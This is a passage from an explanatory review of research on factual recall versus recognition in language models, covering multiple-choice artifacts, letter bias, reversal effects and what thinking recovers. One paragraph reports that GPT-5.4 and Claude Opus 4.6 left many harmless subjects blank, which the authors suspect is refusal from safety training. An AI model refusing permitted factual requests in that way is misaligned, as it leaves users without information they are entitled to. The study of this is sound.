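The results by direction narrow this range. Among the facts it has encoded, GPT-5 passes both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. The shortfall is 35% with all four questions and 17% with the direct questions alone, so about half comes from adding the reverse questions. The direct questions are the fairer comparison because they have the same answer as the encoding questions, which never ask for the band. But even the 17% comes from comparing success on both direct questions with success on either of two encoding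 questions.

Calderon and colleagues checked several of their other choices. When they raised the pass mark from half of the gradable responses to 99% (in practice, all of them), the strongest models still encoded nearly every fact. A second grading model agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 responses. In 104 comparisons, they found no significant difference between how many facts a model passed with formal and everyday wordings, but these comparisons don't show whether it passed the same facts. None of the checks used the same rule for the tests with and without the passage, which would be the simplest way to find out how much of the gap comes from the difference in rules.

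### A hint and a list of options

The encoding test is a recall test with a strong cue, much like the category names that Tulving and Pearlstone gave students. The passage about Love and Money includes the city, the year and the other members, but the model still has to produce Paterson's name, which a multiple-choice question would supply. A model might therefore not recognise a fact that it has encoded but cannot recall, so the 26% and 34% above don't measure how many facts models recognise but cannot produce.

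The multiple-choice questions have their own safeguards against guessing. A model gets eight attempts at each question and needs five correct choices to pass. The right answer appears twice in each of the four positions, so a model that always chose the same letter would be right only twice. Blind guessing would pass a question less than 3% of the time. Partial knowledge is harder to exclude. In the question whose answer is Bobby Paterson, two of the three wrong options are James Grant and Stuart Kerr, who were both in Friends Again. The question says that the bassist joined three former members of that band, so a model that knows who was in Friends Again can rule both out.

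### Rare facts and reversed questions

Rare facts are much harder to recall than popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth, using page views as a rough measure of how well known a fact is. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Earlier researchers had usually attributed poor performance on rare facts to models not storing them, but Calderon and colleagues argue that for the strongest models the main problem is now recall.

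Gemini 3 Pro fails to encode less than 1% of popular facts, and it encodes but fails to recall about 15%. For rare facts, it fails to encode between 5% and 6%, and it encodes but fails to recall about 35%. Roughly four-fifths of the extra failures on rare facts are therefore failures of recall.

Rarity still matters for encoding. The share of facts the model has not encoded is eleven times as high for rare facts as for popular ones, while the share of encoded facts it cannot recall is only 2.4 times as high. This model does so well on the encoding test that there is little room for a difference in percentage points. Both results could also come from a single graded memory strength that is lower for rare facts.

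The reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues documented, is a separate effect. One proposed explanation is that models are trained to predict later words from earlier ones. A text that mentions Love and Money before Paterson gives a model practice in predicting the bassist from the band, but not the reverse.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, and 12 of them did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when the questions were open. When the questions came with four answer options, nine models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. The difference between the two formats remained when the team included facts that the models had not encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people with people. The researchers conclude that the models have the association in both directions, and that the reversal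 curse is a failure to recall it.

A one-way association could produce the same result. The reverse question about Paterson offers the bands Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue as options. A model that can only get from a band to its bassist could check whether each option leads to Paterson. The open version gives it no band to start from. The multiple-choice scores therefore show that the models have some link between the two names, but not that the link works in both directions.

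### What thinking recovers

Many recent models generate text, called thinking, before they answer. Developers train them to do this mainly for mathematics and programming. Thinking also helps with questions that have no intermediate steps, such as who played bass in a band, though the reason is less obvious. In models with this training, it recovers 40 to 65% of the facts that they have encoded but do not know without it. It helps most where recall is weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gains 20 percentage points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. GPT-5 gains 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which nearly closes its gap between the two directions.

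Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make a model's answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by chance. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts, for example working out which Manchester club would have hosted a new band like Oasis. Or it might help the model find a stored fact. More variety cannot be the whole explanation, because the models trained to think also answer more questions correctly nearly every time. Inference is harder to rule out. Thinking recovers less than 20% of the facts that a model has not encoded, which suggests that it mostly helps the model find stored facts, but a model that has not encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

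The benefit seems to depend on training. When simply told to reason step by step, the Gemma models were more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to be right consistently.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of what a model writes while thinking from the effect of writing at all. They used three models whose thinking can be switched on and off, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1,000 short factual questions from each of two datasets, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and counted it as solved if any of them was right. Thinking raised the number of solved questions, and the gain often grew with the number of samples. A model that guesses a different year each time will sometimes hit the right one, so this measure shows which answers a model can reach, not which facts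 it reliably recalls.

One experiment replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length itself mattered. A model performs a fixed amount of calculation for each token, and the extra tokens apparently allowed it to do more. On SimpleQA-Verified the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then shrank, and no amount of filler matched real thinking.

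Much of the rest comes from what the model writes while thinking. Gekhman and colleagues listed the facts the model had mentioned in its thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the list to the same model with thinking off. This recovered most of the benefit. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model without thinking named Jitari Malla. With a list of the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra. With meaningless text of about the same length, it named the seventh king. The model had in effect written its own cue, though the list also made the question easier by ruling out nine candidates.

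The facts a model recalls as cues while thinking can be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each sample of thinking. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of the samples with only correct facts led to the right answer, compared with 32.2% of those with at least one false fact. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains part of this difference, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared samples for the same question. Keeping only the samples whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions and from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified.

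Models may not yet reason in the way that is best for recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) gave four models trivia questions with and without an instruction to think step by step. The instruction improved the models' recall, although they don't need it for mathematics, where they already reason well. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers improved recall further. Columbia University's *Helping Language Models Reason to Remember the Knowledge They Already Have*, a short account of the same work, illustrates the idea with the capital of Australia. A person might run through Sydney and Melbourne before remembering that the country built a city to be its capital. If a model ranks Canberra third, as in the invented example earlier, similar reasoning could be enough to move it to first place.

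### The same questions without the options

Medical exams provide a more direct comparison, because researchers can ask the same question with and without its options. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal did this in September 2026 with 12 models and 2,576 questions. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them, and every model dropped by between 24 and 40 percentage points. The newest model, GPT-5.6 Luna (July 2026), scored highest without the options, but its accuracy still fell from about 90% to about 66%, as calculated from the published scores and costs.

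Lucky guesses explain only a small part of the drop. The standard correction for guessing among four options lowers the average multiple-choice score from 82.3% to 76.4%, which still leaves a gap of about 25 points.

Other parts of the gap may have little to do with recall. Only one of the three question sets, with 1,000 questions, asks for single facts. The others describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or the next step in treatment. Without options, such a question can have several defensible answers, but the grading model accepts only the one in the answer key. The two runs may also have differed in more than whether options were given, since the models processed about 2,200 tokens per question (prompt and response combined) in the multiple-choice run and about 700 in the open one.

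Nananukul and Kejriwal also showed each model only the options and asked it to reconstruct the question, as a rough test of whether it had seen the question in training. The best models succeeded about a quarter of the time. Models scored higher on the questions they could reconstruct than on the others, by 7.4 points with options and 14.5 points without. Familiarity apparently helps recall more than recognition, much as popularity affected recall more than encoding in the Wikipedia tests. But questions with distinctive options may be easier both to reconstruct and to answer.

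The gap varies greatly with the questions, even for a single model. *ROUNDS* (2026), which tested seven models on medical diagnosis, found that average accuracy fell most on a set of skin diseases, from 79.7% with options to 44.3% without. Qwen3-4B, a small model, lost 54 points on this set but only 17 on questions from the US medical licensing exam.

Outside medicine, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 exam questions as multiple choice, true or false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. Each question had three wordings in each format, and a model passed if it got at least two right. GLM4-9B, a small model, passed 63% of the questions as true or false, 48% as multiple choice, 27% as open questions and 25% as fill-in-the-blank. It passed 76.7% of the questions in at least one format but only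 12.1% in all four.

Neither of the last two figures is a good estimate of how much the model knows. Blind guessing would pass half of the questions in the true-or-false format alone, so much of the 76.7% could be luck. The 12.1% is stricter because it requires success in all four formats, including the two without options. It could not have been higher than 25%, the score for blanks. If success in each format were independent of success in the others, the model would have passed only about 2% of the questions in all four, so the formats draw on something in common, although passing in one is far from guaranteeing a pass in another.

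Larger models are more consistent. In the 2024 Llama 3.1 family, the 8-billion-parameter model passed 6.7% of the questions in all four formats, and the 70-billion-parameter model passed 15.3%. GLM4-32B passed 26%. Some of the questions require reasoning as well as a stored fact, so these results do not measure recall alone.

Training can narrow the gap. After Liu and colleagues trained GLM4-9B on other questions in each of the four formats, it passed 19.6% of the test questions in all four, and its score on open questions, which require recall, rose from 27% to 34%. Extra training on multiple choice alone raised the multiple-choice score from 48% to 53% but left the open-question score and the share passed in all four formats unchanged.

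### Asking for everything at once

Even an open question gives a cue about which fact to recall. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) removed this cue too by giving models only the name of a subject, such as a person or place, and asking for every fact they could give about it. They compared the answers with facts from Wikipedia and other web pages, about 110 per subject on average. They tested 20 models in September and October 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

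Gemini 3 Flash stated the largest share of the reference facts of any model, 34.9%, and the reference pages supported 64% of what it wrote. GPT-5.4 stated 26.4% of the facts, and the pages supported 84.4% of its statements. GPT-5 Nano stated only 8.9% of the facts, but the pages supported 92.8% of its statements.

Despite these low figures, the models may still know the facts they left out. Giordano and Razniewski did not ask about those facts individually or test whether the models recognized them, so their results cannot be compared with a recognition score for the same facts. The prompt also suggested 50 to 100 facts for a very popular subject and only five or ten for a less popular one, which discourages a model from covering all 110. When the researchers varied these numbers, GPT-5.4's share rose from 20.7% to 27.4%, so the wording of the request explained some of the shortfall but not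 most of it.

More thinking made little difference to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro here. Claude Opus 4.6 recalled 17.2% of the facts at its lowest setting and 30.6% at its highest, mainly because it declined to answer less often. It left 90 of 500 subjects blank at the lowest setting and 15 at the highest. GPT-5.4 also returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for no more than 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that it was declining to talk about people, perhaps because of its safety training, rather than that it knew nothing about them.

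## How multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests mislead

Comparing a model's recognition and recall scores makes sense only if both are accurate, and a recognition score can be too high or too low. A model can pass a multiple-choice or yes-or-no question about a fact it does not know, for example because the wrong options are obviously wrong, which makes the gap between recognition and recall look larger than it is. It can also fail a question about a fact it does know, for example because it favours a particular option letter, and this makes the gap look smaller.

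### Choosing an answer without seeing the question

Removing the question is a simple way to test whether the options give away the answer. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) did this in *Artifacts or Abduction* with four models, including LLaMA-2, and three benchmarks: MMLU, the school-science set ARC, and HellaSwag, in which a model chooses how an everyday scene continues. Each prompt showed 5 to 25 lists of options with the correct letter marked, then a new list. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always choosing the letter that was most often correct would have. LLaMA-2 had the largest margin, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above that baseline.

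Memorised test questions do not seem to explain these results. When all four options carried the text of the right answer, so that only a model that remembered the letter could choose correctly, the models did no better than the baseline. Comparing the options with each other helped, since on ARC and MMLU the models did worse when they saw one option at a time and judged it true or false than when they saw all four together. LLaMA-2 could sometimes work out the missing question from the options. Of 43 guesses on ARC that led it to the right answer, 42% meant the same as the original question.

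Prompting a model reveals only the clues it happens to use. To find out how many clues the options contain, Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option from the options alone (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, 2025). They trained it on one part of each benchmark and tested it on another. The last column below applies the standard correction for guessing.

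| Benchmark | Blind guessing | Trained on options only | After the guessing correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, version 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Some of these benchmarks were made to fix earlier ones. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, which makes blind guessing harder, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options, and the trained model scored slightly higher than on MMLU. TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, originally had four options, and a model could do well by picking the odd one out. The second version has two options, but they still differ enough for the trained model to score 83%. The same method scored 87% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up part of HellaSwag.

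These scores show how much information the options contain, but an ordinary model may not use that information. Before this training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on the MMLU-Pro options.

Newer models also do well without seeing the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where guessing would give about 25%. Reasoning before answering improved the options-only score in 15 of 36 cases, compared with 25 of 36 when the model could also see the question.

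The models' written reasoning suggests how they answered without seeing the question. Some used silly clues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often they used real knowledge, for example to reject a food chain in which spiders eat grass. They also guessed the missing question. Among ARC answers that relied on such a guess, the guess matched the real question 83% of the time when the answer was right and 9% when it was wrong. Written reasoning does not always reflect what caused an answer, but GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from the reasoning more than 90% of the time.

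A model that works out the question from the options alone and then answers it probably knows the fact, so a high options-only score doesn't always mean the test is faulty. A model is much less likely to work out the question when it is a short factual one about names. Nobody could tell from a list of four bands, for example, that the question was about a first gig at the Boardwalk.

### What changes when the question is there

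A model that can answer without seeing the question may still use the question when it is given. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tests this with 820 two-option questions built from six benchmarks, mostly of common sense. Each pair of options appears with two questions, and each option is the correct answer to one of them. For example, "the sun" might be the answer to one question and "the rain" the answer to the other. A model that ignored the questions would get half of them right.

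Balepur and Rudinger ranked 12 models by their scores on these questions, and again by their scores on the original benchmarks. The two rankings were very similar, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.88 or 0.91, depending on the number of examples in the prompt. They conclude that the models did not owe their rankings mainly to shortcuts in the answer options. But the rankings would also be similar if all the models relied on shortcuts to a similar degree, so this result does not show how much of any one model's score comes from knowledge.

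A model can also use the question to guess, by eliminating weak options or choosing the option that best fits the question's wording. Tests that leave out the question cannot detect this. One way to detect it is to compare the model's choices with its answers when it has no options. Chandak and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-7B on hard mathematics problems. They measured agreement between the multiple-choice results and the correctness of the open answers using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was only 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had chosen the right option but produced a wrong open answer.

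The models' responses suggest that elimination played a part. When given options, models typically tried to solve the problem first. If their answer was not listed, they tried again or checked the options one by one. Fit alone was a very poor guide, as agreement fell to 0.07 when the researchers chose the option that was the most probable continuation of the problem. Fit may work better for names and dates than for mathematics, where the right number need not look more natural than a wrong one.

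### Favourite letters

The order of the options can change a model's answer. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models and found that many were biased toward certain option letters. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% on the standard MMLU, 68.2% when the right answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D. Moving the right answer from A to D therefore changed the model's response from right to wrong on at least 27% of the questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score ranged from 60.9% when the right answer was always D to 74.2% when it was always C.

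A model that favours option A may be favouring the letter or the first position. To find out which, Zheng and colleagues measured how much GPT-3.5 Turbo's success at finding the right answer on MMLU varied across the four options. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points with normal labels and 5.1 with the letters in a random order. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its choice. The letters therefore mattered more than the positions, although some other models also favoured certain positions. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order did not help, nor did asking it to reason first.

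Letter preferences cause both kinds of error. A model that tends to choose A gets some questions right by chance and gets others wrong that it could have answered. These errors partly cancel out in an average over many questions, but not in a study that classifies individual facts as recognised or not.

### Right answers inside a model that chooses wrongly

A model's internal activations may also contain information about the right option that its choice does not reflect. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) looked for such information in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* using a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations for each option. They trained the probe on questions with known answers, then compared its accuracy with the model's on other questions.

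On TruthfulQA, the probe scored 80.1% against Qwen 2.5 7B's 58.8%, and 76.3% against Llama 3.1 8B's 56.7%. On a test of age stereotypes, it beat Llama by 29 points. But on most of the benchmarks that test knowledge, the probe and the model scored almost the same. On ARC, on a set of medical research questions, and on the science and social-science parts of MMLU, the probe's accuracy ranged from 0.6 points below the model's to 0.2 points above it. On the humanities part of MMLU, the probe scored about three points higher.

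The large differences may come from the probe's training rather than from knowledge the model has but doesn't use. Unlike the model, the probe learned from labelled examples of the same test, so it could have picked up what right answers in that test look like. Chandak and colleagues got 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA without using the questions, which shows that such patterns exist. In the stereotype test, the right answer to about half of the questions is that the text does not give enough information. Llama chose this answer in only 13 to 27% of cases and the probe in 38 to 51%. The probe could have reached its higher rate just by learning that this answer is common.

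Park and colleagues also used the probe to adjust the models' internal activations towards the option it favoured. This raised Llama's TruthfulQA score from 56.7% to as much as 73.5%. To test the effect beyond multiple choice, they applied the same kind of adjustment to Qwen while it answered TruthfulQA questions without options, and its accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2%. Some of what the probe finds may therefore help with open answers, but much less than the multiple-choice results suggest. The study gives little reason to think that, on ordinary factual questions, models often have the right option available internally and choose another.

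### Agreeing with whatever is proposed

Including wrong answers in a yes-or-no test exposes a model that always says yes, but a milder tendency to agree is harder to spot. Suppose a model accepts 95% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones. It clearly has some information, but it would score 95% on a test with only right answers and 70% on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

Chandak and colleagues saw this tendency when they had strong models judge open answers to difficult exam questions without a reference answer. More than 80% of the mistakes by DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini were cases where the model accepted a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues balanced the numbers of true and false statements in their exam questions to keep this tendency from raising scores.

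Models can also reject answers that they would give. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) found in *RankAlign* that "fruit" was the most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" for a small model, Gemma-2-2B, but the model answered no when asked whether olives are fruit. Across many pairs of things and categories, the model's scores for producing a category and for accepting it correlated at 0.76. Among the correct pairs alone the correlation was 0.55, so part of the higher figure arises because both scores tend to be higher for right categories than for wrong ones.

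### When choosing is no easier than producing

Several studies question the common assumption that recognising an answer is always easier than producing one. Much of their evidence comes from tasks other than factual recall.

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with people on 13 language benchmarks, both at writing responses and at choosing them. On 10 of the 13, at least one model did better than people at writing but worse at choosing, and on 7 both models did. West and colleagues suggest that training rewards models directly for producing text, but rewards understanding only where it helps them produce it.

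This result compares the models with people, and does not mean that the models wrote better than they chose. The scoring also differed, because human judges could accept any suitable written response, while only one option counted as correct. The 13 benchmarks cover dialogue, summaries, common sense, logical inference and questions about a given text, and none tests short facts from memory. The effect of the distractors is the result most relevant to factual tests. When GPT-4 had to choose the right summary of a news article, it scored 100% with easy distractors and 19% with hard ones.

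Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured how often models' answers match their later judgements of those answers. They open with ChatGPT, which in September 2023 answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but said "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. A model that calls every answer correct would always pass a simple check of this kind, so Li and colleagues randomised which response would be consistent. In their trivia task, the model wrote one correct and one misleading answer, then was shown both in random order and asked to pick the correct one.

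GPT-4's choices matched the answers it had generated 76% of the time on average across six tasks, where random choices would match 50% of the time. The rate was 95.3% on trivia, the only task that tests stored facts, compared with 75.6% on arithmetic and 62.0% on a harder arithmetic puzzle. Matching answers can still be wrong, as when a model gives Bruce Willis's real first name as John and then picks John over Walter, the correct name.

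Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested whether models can pick out the best of their own answers. A model answered each question several times and then chose one of its answers. The researchers compared the accuracy of the chosen answer with that of one picked at random. They used four benchmarks, of which TriviaQA is the clearest test of factual recall. TruthfulQA also asks about facts but mainly tests misconceptions, and the other two cover mathematics and following instructions.

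| Model | Random answer on TriviaQA | Chosen answer on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79.9% | 80.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 53.2% | 56.4% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 37.1% | 20.2% |

Only two of the 56 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain from choosing. Both were on TriviaQA, for GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B.

The small gains may not mean that the models judge poorly, because choosing can help only when some of a model's answers to a question are right and others wrong. Suppose a model gets 75 out of 100 questions right every time, gets 15 wrong every time, and is right half the time on the other 10. A random answer is correct 80% of the time, and even a perfect judge would raise this only to 85%. Jiang and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes such mixed cases rarer than at 1. LLaMA-2 7B, however, chose much worse than at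 random, so its choices must have followed something other than correctness.

A model's own wrong answers are also especially hard distractors, as in the earlier birthday example. When Jiang and colleagues replaced these distractors with correct answers to other TriviaQA questions, the models were far better at choosing the right answer than at producing it.

How a model was trained may matter too. Two models trained to fill in missing text gained more from choosing than models trained only to predict what comes next. On TriviaQA, Flan-T5-XXL went from 28.7% to 34.5% and Flan-UL2 from 52.7% to 56.9%. The two groups also learned from different data, so the training method is only one possible reason.

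### Correct answers that a model rarely gives

A model that accepts an answer may seldom produce it, because it usually gives another correct one. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, give the example of "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". A good judge should accept both as names for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, but most people would say "heart attack". To fairly compare judging with producing, they correct for how readily a model gives each answer.

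Let V be the probability that the model considers an answer correct, G the probability that it gives this answer when asked for a correct one, and W the probability that it gives it when asked for a wrong one. Suppose the model never deliberately gives the opposite of what it was asked for. Then G = V × a, where a is the average probability of giving this answer when the model considers it correct. Similarly, W = (1 − V) × b, where b is the average probability of giving it, when asked for a wrong answer, if the model considers it wrong. Dividing one equation by the other gives

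V / (1 − V) = (G / W) × (b / a).

If an answer is equally easy to say in both situations, a and b are equal and cancel out of G / W. In an invented example, V is 95% for both names, a and b are both 60% for "heart attack", and both are 10% for "myocardial infarction". The model then gives "heart attack" 57% of the time when asked for a correct answer and 3% of the time when asked for a wrong one. It gives "myocardial infarction" 9.5% and 0.5% of the time. "Heart attack" is six times as likely to appear in each case, but G / W is 19 for both names, which matches the model's equal confidence in them.

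Real models do not follow these assumptions exactly, and they get little practice at giving wrong answers on request. Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless used the corrected score to train models on instruction following, programming, and naming the categories that things belong to. Only the last task tests factual knowledge. Their method brought the models' production and judgement closer together than earlier methods had. In a test with one short answer and a grader that accepts synonyms, competition between correct answers should matter less, but an unusual name may still be hard to produce.

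### One question and its remedies

The question about the Boardwalk shows what testers can do about these errors. Its options are A) Oasis, B) Blur, C) Pulp and D) the Stone Roses. The table gives the chance that each of four imaginary models picks Oasis. In the last three columns, the tester puts Oasis in each position once and requires at least three correct choices out of four, as Xia and colleagues did. The "Manchester bands" column replaces Blur and Pulp with the Smiths and the Fall.

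| Model | Asked once | Options rotated | Rotated, Manchester bands only | Rotated, question removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Knows only that the Boardwalk was in Manchester | 50% | 31% | 5% | 5% |
| Always picks Oasis as the most famous band | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Knows the fact | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% |

Rotating the options exposes a model that always answers A, but is much less effective against one that eliminates wrong options. The model that knows only the city still passes 31% of the time if it makes a new guess for each order.

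Rotating the options can also let a model that knows something pass despite preferring one letter, if the tester averages its probabilities instead of counting its choices. Zheng and colleagues treat the probability of choosing a letter as proportional to the model's preference for that letter times its belief in the option beside it. Suppose a model's belief is 40% for Oasis and 20% for each other band, and its letter preferences are 10% for A, 20% each for B and C, and 50% for D. It picks Oasis only when Oasis is at D, so it fails the three-out-of-four rule. That rule stops a model from passing because of its letter preference but doesn't correct for the preference. Averaging the probabilities over the four orders does correct for it, giving Oasis 38% and each other band about 21%, so the model passes.

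**Harder distractors** expose models that answer by elimination. If all four options are Manchester bands, knowing the city doesn't help. In a 2025 study, Balepur and colleagues repaired a real question in a similar way. It asked which object could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat (a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle). Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because it was the one thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the glass bottle. However, harder distractors do not remove a model's preference for famous names or for particular answer letters.

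**Removing the question** exposes a model that always picks the most famous band. A model that relies on the question should pick Oasis only by chance when the question is missing. But a model may pick Oasis without the question and still know where the band first played, so discarding the item could exclude a fact the model knows. The paired questions of Balepur and Rudinger avoid this problem. The tester could keep the same options and also ask which band recorded "Fools Gold", which a model that always picks Oasis would get wrong because the answer is the Stone Roses.

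A yes-or-no test can catch a model that says yes to everything by including questions whose correct answer is no. For example, the model must say yes to "Did Oasis play their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" and no to the same question about the Stone Roses. A model answering at random would get both right 25% of the time, or all four right about 6% of the time if it also had to reject Blur and Pulp. The wrong bands should also be plausible, because a model that knows only that the club was in Manchester could reject Blur, who are from London.

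This remedy can also fail a model that gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one. If the model gives "True" a probability of 90% for Oasis and 70% for the Stone Roses, it answers "True" to both and fails. It would pass if the test compared the two probabilities, but the test would then be a choice between two options again.

A test of this kind can also get the average right while misjudging individual questions. On the mathematics problems, Chandak and colleagues required Qwen2.5-7B to accept the right option and reject every wrong one. The model passed this test about 50% of the time and gave correct open answers about 52% of the time, but the agreement score between the two results was only 0.43. With both rates so close to half, that score means the results differed on more than a quarter of the problems.

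Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the options and having a language model compare each open answer with a reference answer. The test then measures recall and no longer shows what the tested model can recognise. They also had to drop more than half of the items when they tried this on MMLU-Pro and a set of difficult science questions, many of which did not specify a single answer without their options.

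## Answers a model never produces but can still pick out or be prompted to give

Two studies tested whether a model that repeatedly fails to give the right answer might still know it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small models. On 9% of the questions, a classifier that read the model's internal activations ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. Xia and colleagues gave six models 21 attempts to name a word from its definition, then told them the first letter of each word they had missed. In English, the models then produced the right word in 62% of cases, compared with 11% when they tried again without the letter. The trained classifier and the first letter may each supply part of the answer.

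### What a run of failures can rule out

If a model has a fixed chance *p* of giving the right answer on each sample, the chance that it misses *n* times in a row is (1 − p)^n.

| Chance of the right answer per sample | No success in 20 samples | No success in 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | practically 0% |
| 1% | 82% | 0.004% |
| 0.3% | 94% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 90% |

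If *n* samples all miss the answer, solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 5% for *p* gives the 95% upper limit on the model's chance of giving it in any one sample. This limit is roughly 3/*n*, so it falls from the earlier 14% for 20 samples to 0.3% for 1,000. But even 1,000 misses cannot distinguish an answer that the model would give once in 10,000 attempts from one that it would never give.

Xia and colleagues' 21st attempt uses greedy decoding, so it is not a random draw and does not belong in this formula. But if it misses, no single correct wording can have a probability above 50%. An answer cannot be more probable than any of its tokens, so each token of such a wording would also have a probability above 50%, and greedy decoding would choose them all. Twenty random misses already make this practically certain, because if such a wording existed, the chance of missing it 20 times would be less than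 one in a million.

A second round of sampling gives a better idea of how far below the limit the true chances lie. When Xia and colleagues drew 20 more samples for the words that models had missed, the right word appeared for 11.2% of the English failures and 4.5% of the Chinese ones. The chances probably differ widely between words, with some missed through bad luck and others having almost no chance of appearing. If every English failure had the same chance, it would be about 0.6% per sample, and 1,000 samples would turn up nearly all of the words. Either way, a word that a model "cannot name" in this study may be one it names occasionally.

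Gekhman and colleagues had a more direct method because they could calculate the exact probability of the reference answer. That probability covers only one wording, so the 1,000 samples serve as a check on whether the model gives the same answer in other words.

### Knowledge as a ranking

*Inside-Out* defines knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers. A scoring method first gives every candidate answer a number. The researchers then form every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect candidate, and calculate

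K = (pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score) / (all pairs)

A tie counts as a failure. If K is 1, every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, which Gekhman and colleagues call perfect knowledge of the fact. The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question, but they used only one wording per question to save computing time.

In the invented example of Australia's capital, Canberra was more probable than Perth, Adelaide and Hobart but less probable than Sydney and Melbourne. It ranks higher in three of its five pairs, so K is 60%. Adding 95 small towns that are less probable than Canberra would raise K to 98% without any change in the model. K therefore means little without the list of wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues took the wrong answers from the model's own samples, so they are the mistakes the model is most likely to make.

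K also depends on the scoring method, and the study compares four. The first is the probability that the model would write the answer, and the second averages this over the answer's length. The third is P(True), here calculated as the probability of "A: correct" relative to "B: incorrect". The researchers call these three *external* because they use only the model's output probabilities. The fourth score comes from a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. If it gives a significantly higher average K than every external method, the researchers say the model has *hidden knowledge*.

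The three models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions asked whom a person had married, which company produced something, which record label represented an artist, or who wrote a book. Such questions are hard to guess because they have many possible answers, and usually only one is right. For each question, the researchers generated one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. The reference answer did not appear for 64% of the questions, so they added it. For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct in any wording.

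A different model, Qwen2.5 14B, decided which samples matched the reference answer. The researchers checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand and estimated that between 91% and 100% of the answers it accepted were correct, depending on the type of question. Labelling errors matter most for perfect knowledge, because a single one can change the result for a question.

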